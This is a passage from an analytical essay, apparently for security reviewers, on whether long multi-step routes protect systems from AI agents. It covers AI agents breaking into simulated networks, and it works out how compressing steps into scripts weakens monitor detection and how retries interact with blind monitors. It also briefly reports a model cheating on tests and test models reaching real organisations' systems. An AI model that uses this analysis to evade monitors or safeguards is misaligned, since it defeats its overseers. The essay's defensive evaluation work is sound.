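| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for four (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | up to 200 | reliably solved |
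| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks (Shojaee and colleagues) | 255 | accuracy collapsed |
| Tower of Hanoi, 15 disks, as a program (Lawsen) | 32,767 | very high accuracy in a small test |

The two sides disagree about what the models can do, but they agree that the number of moves is a bad guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Lawsen explains that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a shorter puzzle may require real choices. Shojaee and colleagues found the same mismatch between length and difficulty in their data. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen one. Both explanations could be right, since the first is about structure in the route and the second is about what the planner already knows.

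Within a single puzzle, models failed more often as the number of moves grew. A longer route may therefore give a defender some protection, but only if the system has to write out every move. Adding disks made the Tower of Hanoi much harder for a model that had to list the moves. It makes almost no difference to a model that is allowed to submit a program, because the same few lines of code solve any number of disks. A reviewer should therefore check whether anything in the system's environment will run code that the system writes.

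Eight disks is not a fixed limit, either. These models all date from 2025, and by November of that year *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a system that split a task into small pieces and completed over a million steps without a mistake, which is the number that 20 disks require. Its developers also had to answer the objection that one could simply write code.

### Three versions of the six locks

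The description of the six-lock puzzle so far leaves open whether the locks share a code. In one version, all six open to the same four-action code. In a second, there are two kinds of lock, each with its own code. In a third, the six codes are unrelated. The route has 24 steps in every version, but the number of distinct subproblems is one in the first, two in the second and six in the third.

The table shows what this does to the planner's work. It assumes an empty library, and a planner that can choose an instruction such as "repeat this code six times", as any system that writes programs can. For locks of two kinds, the planner doesn't know in advance which lock is of which kind. (All the arithmetic is the author's.)

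| | Identical locks | Two kinds | Unrelated locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct subproblems | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Codes to learn | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Decisions needed to specify the route | 5 | 9 | 24 |
| Attempts if the planner can tell when each lock opens | at most 10,005 | at most 20,008 | at most 60,000 |
| Sequences to examine if only the sixth lock gives a signal | $10^4$ | about $3.1 \times 10^9$ | $10^{24}$ |

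With identical locks, the planner makes four decisions to choose a code and one to repeat it. That fits within the depth limit of eight, although nobody gave the planner a subroutine. It also doesn't need to know when each lock opens, because it can try each of the 10,000 codes on all six locks in a row and check whether the last one opens. It therefore avoids searching the $10^{24}$ sequences that made the flat search look hopeless. Adding a seventh identical lock would make the route four steps longer without increasing the number of codes to try.

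The planner can't know beforehand that the locks are identical, but it should always try the repeated codes first. If the locks turn out to differ, it has wasted only 10,000 sequences out of a budget of $10^8$.

With two kinds of lock, the planner needs nine decisions, eight for the two codes and one for the order in which to use them. That is one more than the depth limit allows. If only the sixth lock gives a signal, the search is also about 31 times larger than the budget. But this protection is fragile. Labeling each lock by kind reduces the search to about $10^8$ sequences, and feedback at every lock reduces it to 20,008 attempts.

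Six unrelated locks make the planner learn six separate things. If the last lock gives the only signal, the full $10^{24}$ sequences remain. This is the version in which the original claim holds. It's also the most expensive to build and maintain, which is presumably why real organisations tend to buy the same lock six times. (Some measures of network security count distinct flaws for a similar reason.)

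Counting distinct subproblems takes some judgement, because different codes may follow from a single rule. Suppose the six codes are 3141, 5926, 5358, 9793, 2384 and 6264. These are the first 24 digits of pi, but they look unrelated, and a program that searches for repeated codes would find none. If each code is instead its lock's serial number read backwards, the planner would need six macro-operators or a single option, because an option's actions can depend on the serial number. As with Korf's puzzles, a reviewer who finds no short description hasn't shown that there is none.

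A planner may already know six codes even if no rule connects them. Suppose the locks are six common models from six manufacturers, each with a factory code that nobody changed. The planner may have seen every code in its training data or on an earlier task. It then has all six subroutines and needs only six decisions. Varying the safeguards gives a planner more to learn, which helps only if it hasn't already learned it. The reviewer should therefore count both the distinct subproblems on the route and how many of them this particular planner has never seen.

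## Separate finding a plan from carrying it out unnoticed

A planner that already knows the codes to all six locks has little left to work out, but the system still has to take 24 actions to enter them. The best argument for counting steps is that subroutines, outlines and repetition shorten the plan but not its execution. Each action can go wrong, and each can leave a trace that someone might notice, such as a line in a log.

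### Twenty-four chances to fail

If each step works with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the whole route works with probability $p^{24}$. That is 79 per cent if each step is 99 per cent reliable, but 29 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable. The longest route that still succeeds with probability $s$ has about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps, which gives the last two columns of the table (author's arithmetic, here and for all later figures on the puzzle).

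| Reliability per step | Success on 24 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 79% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Whenever the system's error rate falls to a tenth, the defender needs a route about ten times as long to keep the same protection.

Detection compounds in the same way. If a monitor has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting each primitive step, its chance of detecting the 24-step route is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71 per cent. But if the log has only one entry for each script the system calls, the monitor has six events to check, and at 5 per cent each its chance falls to 26 per cent. Compression can therefore weaken detection as well as shorten the plan when the log records the system's decisions but not the steps they trigger. Checking all four steps inside each call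 would raise the chance of detecting that call to 18.5 per cent and restore the 71 per cent chance for the whole route.

False alarms also compound. If each step of ordinary work has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, about 21 per cent of harmless 24-step tasks will raise at least one. An organisation that tires of these may start to ignore single alarms, so detecting one step would no longer lead to a response.

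### Why independence is the weak assumption

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if detection at each step is independent of the others. A monitor that misses the first step will often miss the second for the same reason. Suppose nine monitors in ten cannot detect any step of this kind of route, and the tenth detects each step half the time. The average chance of detecting a step is still 5 per cent, but the chance of detecting the route is 10 per cent, not the 71 per cent that multiplying would give.

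If we don't assume that the steps are independent, a 5 per cent chance of detection at each step could mean anything from a 5 per cent chance over the whole route, if the same runs set off the monitor at every step, to 100 per cent, if each step catches different runs. Mistakes can overlap in the same way, so a system that is 95 per cent reliable at each step has a chance of completing the route between 0 and 95 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the range is 76 to 99 per cent, so the 79 per cent in the table is close to the lowest possible.

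Dependence between steps sometimes helps the defender. One odd event may lead a person to read the rest of the log carefully, which raises the chance of discovery at later steps well above 5 per cent. Either way, tests of single steps can't establish the chance of discovery for the whole route. Measuring that requires running a harmless version of the whole route many times and counting how often the monitor detects it.

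### Following a supplied plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well language models execute a plan when they have no planning to do. They gave the models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, which served as the plan for that turn, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

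All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of this group, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a steady 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would have done so in 86 per cent of them (author's arithmetic), so accuracy per step was falling as the task went on.

Part of the reason was the growing amount of text in the model's context. The rest was an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. To show this, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled long text better but were no less affected by errors. So errors at different steps were again not independent, and here the dependence helps a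 defender.

But models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more in one turn. Among the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were evenly spread, it made about one error every 10,000 steps and would complete a 24-step route of this kind 99.8 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic).

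Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that looking up numbers is much easier than real work with many possible actions, so the figures don't indicate how reliably a system could carry out a real circumvention route. They do show that requiring 24 steps offers little protection when each step is easy for the system. Sinha and colleagues also think that the models in Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test failed in execution, since the models followed the right method for many moves before making a mistake.

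### An agent's half-life

Most evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software work and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. For every minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. If $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability

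$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the $p^{24}$ calculation with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth of it. Ord explains this by describing a long task as a sequence of many parts, where failing any part fails the task.

People did better on long tasks than the model implies. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies a success rate of 0.4 per cent at 12 hours (author's arithmetic; the paper prints 6.25 per cent, the figure for six hours). The actual rate was above 20 per cent. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or perhaps the graph combines results from stronger and weaker people.

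Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing METR's data fitted with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$. Here $c$ sets the time scale, and a $k$ below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Every agent had a $k$ below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Agents would then do better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks beyond their 50 per cent horizon, and a defender who claims that a route is too long is relying on predictions in that range.

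The table compares the two curves with a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, with its slope set to 1 (author's arithmetic).

| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | Length at which success falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 6% | 7 times the 50% horizon |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 0.15 | 20% | 23 times |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 99 times |

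A defender who wants the agent to fail 99 times in 100 would need a route between 7 and 99 times as long as the agent's horizon. The figure depends on which curve is used, and the data barely constrain that choice. Ord has the same difficulty at high success rates, where the two more flexible curves give estimates of the 99 per cent horizon that differ by a factor of 20. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

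Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves can't show a declining hazard. In Zhao's example, half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The average success rate is 74 per cent on ten-minute tasks and still 25 per cent on ten-hour ones. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to decline because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are of the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

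Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated runs. With a constant hazard, two runs of the same task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. For many recent models, both runs succeeded more often than that. On Zhao's assumptions, this suggests either that the hazard rises within a task, as it would if errors piled up, or that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need for them. The result is clearest for five models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it disappears for all ten leading models if the analysis keeps only the tasks on which METR timed people. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and it comes from a single-author preprint that Zhao describes as largely produced with AI assistance.

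The dispute matters because a real route is one particular task, and a reviewer can't tell from an average over many tasks whether that task has a half-life of ten minutes or ten hours.

### Where the measurements reach their ceiling

The 50 per cent horizon is much longer than the 80 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were 59 and 15 minutes. For GPT-5 they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). With a constant hazard, the 80 per cent horizons would have been 19 and 44 minutes (author's arithmetic). The 80 per cent figure also depends heavily on the statistical model. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed it by about a factor of ten.

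The 80 per cent horizon is the length of route that an agent completes dependably. A defender also has to worry about longer routes that the agent completes only occasionally, so a route beyond the horizon is not necessarily safe.

Longer tasks aren't always harder, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A defender who stretches a route from two minutes of human work to 30 may gain very little. They also note that 29 per cent of the human times are expert estimates, because METR had no usable timings for those tasks.

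For the strongest models, the measurements no longer give a firm upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Lee (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, and this model solved some of the hardest in the set. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

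In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. Counting those runs as failures makes sense for ordinary work, but when the test is of a safeguard, an exploited fault may be the success that the defender fears (author's inference). In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

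Some evidence points towards shorter horizons outside the test suite. In a January note, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A defender might therefore be right that a given route is too long for a given system, but no current horizon figure can establish this for a route that would take a human, say, 40 hours.

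### Tested routines

A saved routine can make execution more reliable as well as shortening the plan, because a well-tested script doesn't mistype commands. If each of the six lock routines works 99.9 per cent of the time, the route succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time, although it still contains 24 primitive steps. The defence from execution therefore has the same weakness as the defence from planning, since it depends on what counts as one chance to fail.

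The routine stays this reliable only when conditions match those it was tested in. If the fifth lock is a newer model, the routine for it may fail on every call, even after a hundred earlier successes.

A script also leaves as many traces as the same steps done by hand, assuming the log records them, but it runs faster. In the 5 per cent example, about a third of first detections come in the second half of the route, when there is less left to stop. If the script finishes in a second and a person reads the alarm an hour later, the organisation learns what happened too late to prevent it.

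### Recovering from errors

A mistake ends the attempt only if the system can't repair it. Suppose each step goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the system notices and corrects four errors out of five. Each step then effectively succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the system's chance of completing the whole route rises from 29 to 79 per cent.

A system can recover from a mistake only if it can detect and undo it. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. If the environment gives no sign of an error, the system may continue for many steps from a wrong position. If a wrong action has a permanent effect, such as locking an account, detecting the mistake doesn't help.

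Repairs also take extra steps. If they lengthen the route from 24 steps to 30, the chance that a monitor detects it rises from 71 to 79 per cent.

Very few of METR's tasks are "punishing", according to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent that often succeeds on such tasks through trial and error could do much worse against a safeguard that allows only three wrong codes.

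### Trying again

When failed attempts have little consequence, a system's low reliability gives very little protection. A system that completes the route 29 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Its chances improve further if it can retry one lock at a time, for the same reason that search effort adds across layers instead of multiplying when the planner can confirm each layer. With steps that work 95 per cent of the time, three attempts at the whole route succeed 65 per cent of the time, while up to three attempts at each lock succeed 96 per cent of the time.

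These figures assume that repeated attempts are independent, but often they aren't. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

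If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at a task drawn from the whole group succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and unlimited attempts succeed at most 67 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic). But METR normally makes only six runs per task. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in ten, it will fail all six runs more than half the time. An "always fails" result is therefore weak evidence that a system would still fail if it could try hundreds of times.

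Retries lose most of their value when an attempt can trigger a response. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of failing and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defender. After an unnoticed failure, the system can start again from the first lock, but an alert prevents any further attempts.

| Situation | Chance of completing the route unnoticed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 9% |
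| Unlimited attempts | 15% |
| One attempt by a system that never makes a mistake | 29% |
| Unlimited attempts, nine monitors in ten blind | 90% |

Unlimited attempts help so little in the second row because each new attempt gives the defender up to 24 more chances to notice. If a failure raises an alert, the system gets only one attempt, and its chance of success stays at 9 per cent. Even with perfect execution, that chance is at most 29 per cent, so in this example a good monitor provides more protection than the system's mistakes do.

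The last row uses the earlier example of monitors that mostly can't detect this kind of route. The route still has 24 steps, with an average 5 per cent chance of detection at each. But in nine cases out of ten, the monitors effectively can't detect any of the steps, so the system can keep trying until it succeeds.

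## Compare the estimate with tests of AI agents on long tasks

The six-lock calculations use assumed subroutines and chances of detection, so a reviewer should compare them with what AI agents do in tests. In the closest available experiment, which comes from computer security, researchers let language models attack simulated company networks and varied the size of the steps the models planned in.

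### Incalmo: the same networks, planned in larger pieces

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) set up 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. An agent had to reach valuable data or gain control of important machines, usually by way of other machines. By the researchers' count, this took between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. Their appendix lists 246 tasks for one network, presumably because it divides the work more finely, so even here the length of a route depends on what counts as one task.

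The researchers compared two systems that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the first, the best of the existing systems they had tried, the model issued individual commands. In the second, Incalmo, the model chose among five kinds of high-level task, which roughly match the stages of an intrusion that security specialists describe, and separate programs carried out the tasks. The model wrote its choices as short pieces of code, so it could order the same task for every machine on a list. One decision could therefore cover many commands, repeated across many machines.

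Each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network, and a network counted as a success if it reached at least one asset in at least one attempt. Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the command-level system in 3. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks, while the command-level system did so in none. However, Incalmo reached every asset in only nine networks.

Both systems faced the same networks, so counting primitive steps would predict little difference between them, while counting decisions would predict a large one. But Incalmo differed from the other system in more than its planning vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from shorter plans.

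### Execution and memory improved too

Incalmo's programs carried out each task by established methods, whereas in the command-level system the model had to get every command right. Incalmo also kept its findings in a database that the model could query. The command-level system added every result to a transcript, which in one run reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands. Another Incalmo component searched the known part of the network for possible routes and suggested where to go next. This moved that part of the planning into ordinary software without shortening it, so a count of the model's decisions would not include it.

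The researchers examined the command-level system's logs for two networks and found that 47 to 90 per cent of its commands had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model and the network. This supports the planning explanation, because a menu of five tasks leaves less room for such detours. But the models also used incorrect commands for 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks. An agent would complete ten tasks without an error 54 per cent of the time at the lowest of those rates and 0.5 per cent at the highest (author's arithmetic, assuming independent errors and no second tries), so poor execution alone could explain many of the failures.

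To find out which parts mattered, Singer and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using ten of the networks or fewer.

| Version | What the model chooses | Database and route suggestions for the model | Who carries out the tasks | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo, with ten different models | 5 high-level tasks | yes | fixed programs | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| No database or suggestions | 5 high-level tasks | no | fixed programs | 1 to 5 fewer |
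| No high-level tasks | 19 low-level tasks | yes | fixed programs | 0 of 10 |
| Language models as executors | 5 high-level tasks | yes | language models | 0 of 3 |
| Command-level system | any command | no | the model itself | 2 of 10 |

The version with 19 low-level tasks is the best evidence for compression. Those tasks mirror the ones that Incalmo's programs combine into high-level tasks, and the models still had the database and the suggestions. The main change was that the models had to combine the low-level tasks themselves, and none of the ten then succeeded in any network.

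Even so, the high-level tasks contain knowledge about which small pieces to use and when, so removing them took away expertise as well as compression. The version without them also did slightly worse than the command-level system, which had some success in two of the ten networks. Restricting the model to 19 fixed actions may itself have been a handicap (author's inference). Because the result was zero everywhere, it doesn't show how close the models came to succeeding.

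The version with language models as executors shows that a short plan isn't enough. The planner still chose among five tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how to do each one in at most ten interactions, and the system failed in all three networks. When only one of the five executors was a language model, the result depended on which kind of task it handled. For one kind, the system still succeeded in all three networks. A defender can therefore gain something by making each task hard to carry out, even when the plan has few parts.

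Singer and colleagues conclude that abstraction mattered more than model size. In nine of the ten networks, small models using Incalmo did better than large models issuing commands. On a network modelled on a real breach, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained one file by issuing commands, while the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained every database through Incalmo. "Abstraction" here means all of Incalmo, including the executors and the database. Still, if a reviewer is told that a system is safe because its model is small, they should ask what library it has.

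Incalmo's three failures came on networks where the agent had to survey its surroundings from the inside as well as the outside. The models didn't seem to grasp that the same task can give a different result from a different place. The researchers don't attribute these failures to length. The high-level description had left out an important detail, which is also how outlines fail in classical planning.

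All 40 networks contained only known flaws, and nobody was defending them. The library also suited the task unusually well. Anthropic, which took part in the research, said the team had built some of the tools in an earlier version with these test networks in mind. A planner with a general-purpose library might gain much less, but an attacker who knows which products an organisation uses could have a library that fits just as well.

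### Newer models need less help

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight networks from the same collection. Their agent uses ordinary software tools instead of a menu of five tasks. Singer and colleagues had tried an earlier version, running on Claude Sonnet 4, on ten networks, and it succeeded in none. With Opus 4.6 and an hour per network, the agent reached 67 of 164 targets, including every target in four of the smaller networks.

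The comparison is rough, since some of these networks are much smaller than the ones in the first study. Still, the agent did not have Incalmo's library. Presumably the newer model has learned more of the necessary routines or makes fewer mistakes in carrying them out. The advantage of a hand-built planning vocabulary, 37 networks to 3, was measured on 2025 models, so it could be much smaller now.

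On a commercial practice network with 27 targets, the choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. A single agent reached 14 targets with Opus 4.6 and at most 8 with Opus 4.5, although technical faults cut short most of the Opus 4.5 runs. Teams of agents brought no verified improvement. One team reached 19 targets, but the researchers rejected the result because the agents had found published solutions on the web. A published solution gives a planner a subroutine for the rest of the route, and a reviewer can't find that subroutine by inspecting the planner's own library (author's reading).

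### Thirty-two steps and an unknown number of decisions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network with a full route of 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that none of the seven models tested on it finished the route. With ten million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

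Two months later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank these systems. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10 (author's arithmetic).

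By April, AI agents had completed all 32 steps, so a route of that length doesn't put an undefended network like this beyond their reach. The completed runs don't show that the models compressed the route, however, because a step in this test is a checkpoint that the evaluators chose. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same 32 steps as nine milestones. An agent that finishes the test scores 32 out of 32 whether it issues 300 commands between two checkpoints, deliberating before each command, or writes a program that passes three checkpoints at once.

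AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or about three million per step (author's arithmetic). That leaves room for many decisions, but a token total doesn't show how many the model made, because it also counts tokens used to reread earlier results or repair mistakes. A reviewer would need the transcripts to estimate the number of decisions, and even those omit any choice the model made without writing it down.

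The checkpoints also vary greatly in how long they would take a human expert. In AISI's paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 per cent), but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated an expert would need for the whole route. The completed steps average 16 minutes of expert work and the remaining ten average 48 (author's arithmetic). By April, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole route to 20 hours without changing the number of steps.

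AISI's other simulated network, an industrial control system, has a route of only seven steps, but for a while it gave better protection than the 32-step route on the company network. The models in the paper did badly on it, and in April Mythos Preview, which could finish the 32 steps, couldn't finish these seven. It got stuck in a part of the network with ordinary office technology, so the industrial equipment may not have been the obstacle. In May, the newer version completed the route in 3 of 10 attempts.

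Part of AISI's data does resemble the search calculation. In a search tree, the depth a planner can reach grows with the logarithm of its budget. AISI found that the number of completed steps also grew with the logarithm of the tokens allowed, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with ten million tokens and about 16 with a hundred million. In a search tree with ten choices at every step, ten times the budget would add one step. A gain of about six steps corresponds to about 1.5 choices per step (author's arithmetic, the sixth root of 10).

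That figure isn't a real branching factor, because each checkpoint contains many primitive steps and the extra tokens are also used for execution and second attempts. It does suggest how far off a reviewer could be if they estimated the size of the search by multiplying ten choices over 32 steps. It also suggests that a cap on tokens is a real restriction, though anyone with more money can lift it.

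### Tests with a defender

AISI's simulated company network has no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It announced in May that it was adding active defences, but in July it still described its simulated networks as lacking them. These results give little evidence of how much a long route protects a system by creating chances to detect the attack.

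Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did test agents against other AI agents acting as defenders. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the table shows the results when the defender was also Opus 4.6.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine only | Defender with access to every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
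| Company network | 11 machines in about 4 hours | not tested | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions | not tested | none in about 7 hours |

The zeros for the networks of 6 and 30 machines provide little evidence about long routes. The defenders closed off the machines before the attacker had made any progress, so even a route of three steps would have failed. On the 30-machine network, they did this by making every server unreachable, which would presumably have stopped the organisation's own staff from working.

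Defending a single machine made little difference on the 30-machine network, because the attacker could use equivalent machines beside it. Safeguards work in series only if the attacker has to pass each one. A reviewer who counts layers should therefore check that the attacker can't avoid any of them by using an unguarded equivalent (author's inference).

The company network best fits the argument from execution. The attacker still took over the network's central accounts, because the defender had left its own monitoring system poorly protected. But the attack took three times as long, and the extra eight hours would have given people time to step in. When a smaller model replaced Opus 4.6 as the defender, there was no such delay. The smaller model noticed the attacker sooner but then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker reached 11 machines in under five hours.

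In the network of two organisations, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker's failure in this seven-hour run isn't directly comparable with its success in 48 hours without a defender, because even in the undefended case it had reached only three machines in its first session of about four hours.

Most of these are single runs. On the company network and the network of two organisations, the defender had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the network and its passwords. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the smaller defending model. The results show that an active defender can matter a great deal, but they don't give a chance of detection per step that a reviewer could use in a calculation.

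### An experiment that would isolate compression

To measure compression alone, researchers would have to keep the model, task and executor the same and change only the vocabulary in which the model plans. Botea and colleagues did this for a classical planner, FF, by running it on the same problems with and without macros. None of the tests described here does this for language models, though Incalmo's version with 19 low-level tasks comes closest.

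The experiment could use a simulated warehouse with six locked gates, each with its own four-action code, instead of a security task. This would also be safer, since Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had reached real organisations' systems when the test set-up was mistakenly given internet access.

In the author's own design, one program performs every primitive action, whatever the planner chooses. The model receives a fixed-length summary before each decision, so the planner that makes more decisions doesn't also have a longer transcript to read. Both kinds of planner learn whether a gate has opened only after four actions. Otherwise the flat planner would get more feedback, which could help it as much as compression helps the hierarchical planner. The four conditions then differ only in the menu of choices and in what the model knows about the routines.

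| Condition | The model chooses | The model knows the codes | Choices for 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | single actions | no | 24 |
| Flat with instructions | single actions | yes | 24 |
| Compressed | six gate routines | yes | 6 |
| Compressed with clutter | six gate routines and 34 useless ones | yes | 6 |

The difference between the two flat conditions measures the value of knowing the codes. The difference between "flat with instructions" and "compressed" measures the value of choosing a whole code at once, and adding clutter shows how much a larger menu hinders the model. A small difference in the second comparison could mean either that compression matters little or that the model compresses the route without help, since a model that has seen the codes may plan gate by gate even while it issues single actions. The latter possibility is more worrying for a reviewer, because restricting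 the menu would then achieve nothing.

The researchers should also vary steps and decisions separately. They could lengthen each code to 16 actions, so that the compressed planner still makes six choices but the route takes 96 steps. If its success rate stays the same as on 24 steps, planning difficulty depends on the number of decisions. If the rate falls even though the executor never makes a mistake, something else about the longer route matters too. They could then repeat the test with a fixed error rate for each primitive action to measure the effect of execution errors.

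Token limits should be set with the same care. If both planners get the same total number of tokens, the flat planner has a quarter as many for each choice, and if they get the same number per choice, it has four times as many in total. It would be best to run both versions, because a designer might set either kind of limit.

The task has to be hard enough that the compressed planner sometimes fails and easy enough that the flat planner sometimes succeeds. Otherwise, the result will be another zero that is difficult to interpret. The comparison also needs more runs than these tests usually include. About 42 runs in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level (author's arithmetic).

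## Replace the step count with a better estimate of protection

Until someone runs an experiment like the warehouse test, a reviewer has to use the route itself to estimate protection. Unlike a step count, a good estimate should stay the same when someone describes the route in larger or smaller steps, and it should fall when the planner learns a routine that helps.

### Adding up difficulty with SOLVE+

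Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, rates the difficulty of its simulated attacks before it gives them to models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes the method, which the company published in 2026 as an early version. The people who design a test divide it into steps and rate each step on five skills, such as gathering information and staying hidden. They combine the five ratings into one score per step, usually between 0 and 10. They also give the whole operation a single rating, $o$, for planning and orchestration, which covers putting the tasks in order and keeping track of how they depend on one another. The total is

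$$\text{SOLVE+} = \frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $s_i$ is the score of step $i$. Dividing the orchestration rating by 5 limits its contribution to two points. Subtracting $n-1$ means that a step with a score of zero, for which $e^0 = 1$, adds nothing.

Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. The formula turns every score back into an amount of difficulty, adds the amounts and turns the sum into a score again. For ten steps scored 3.0, the sum is $10 \times 20.1 - 9 \approx 192$, and its logarithm is about 5.3. For 32 such steps the result is about 6.4, so a route more than three times as long scores only 1.2 points more. (These totals and those in the table are the author's arithmetic and leave out orchestration.)

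One step scored 7.0 outweighs 57 steps scored 3.0. The table shows the effect on a ten-step route. In the last two rows, any step the planner already knows counts as zero. This rule is the author's adaptation and is not part of SOLVE+.

| Ten-step route | Score |
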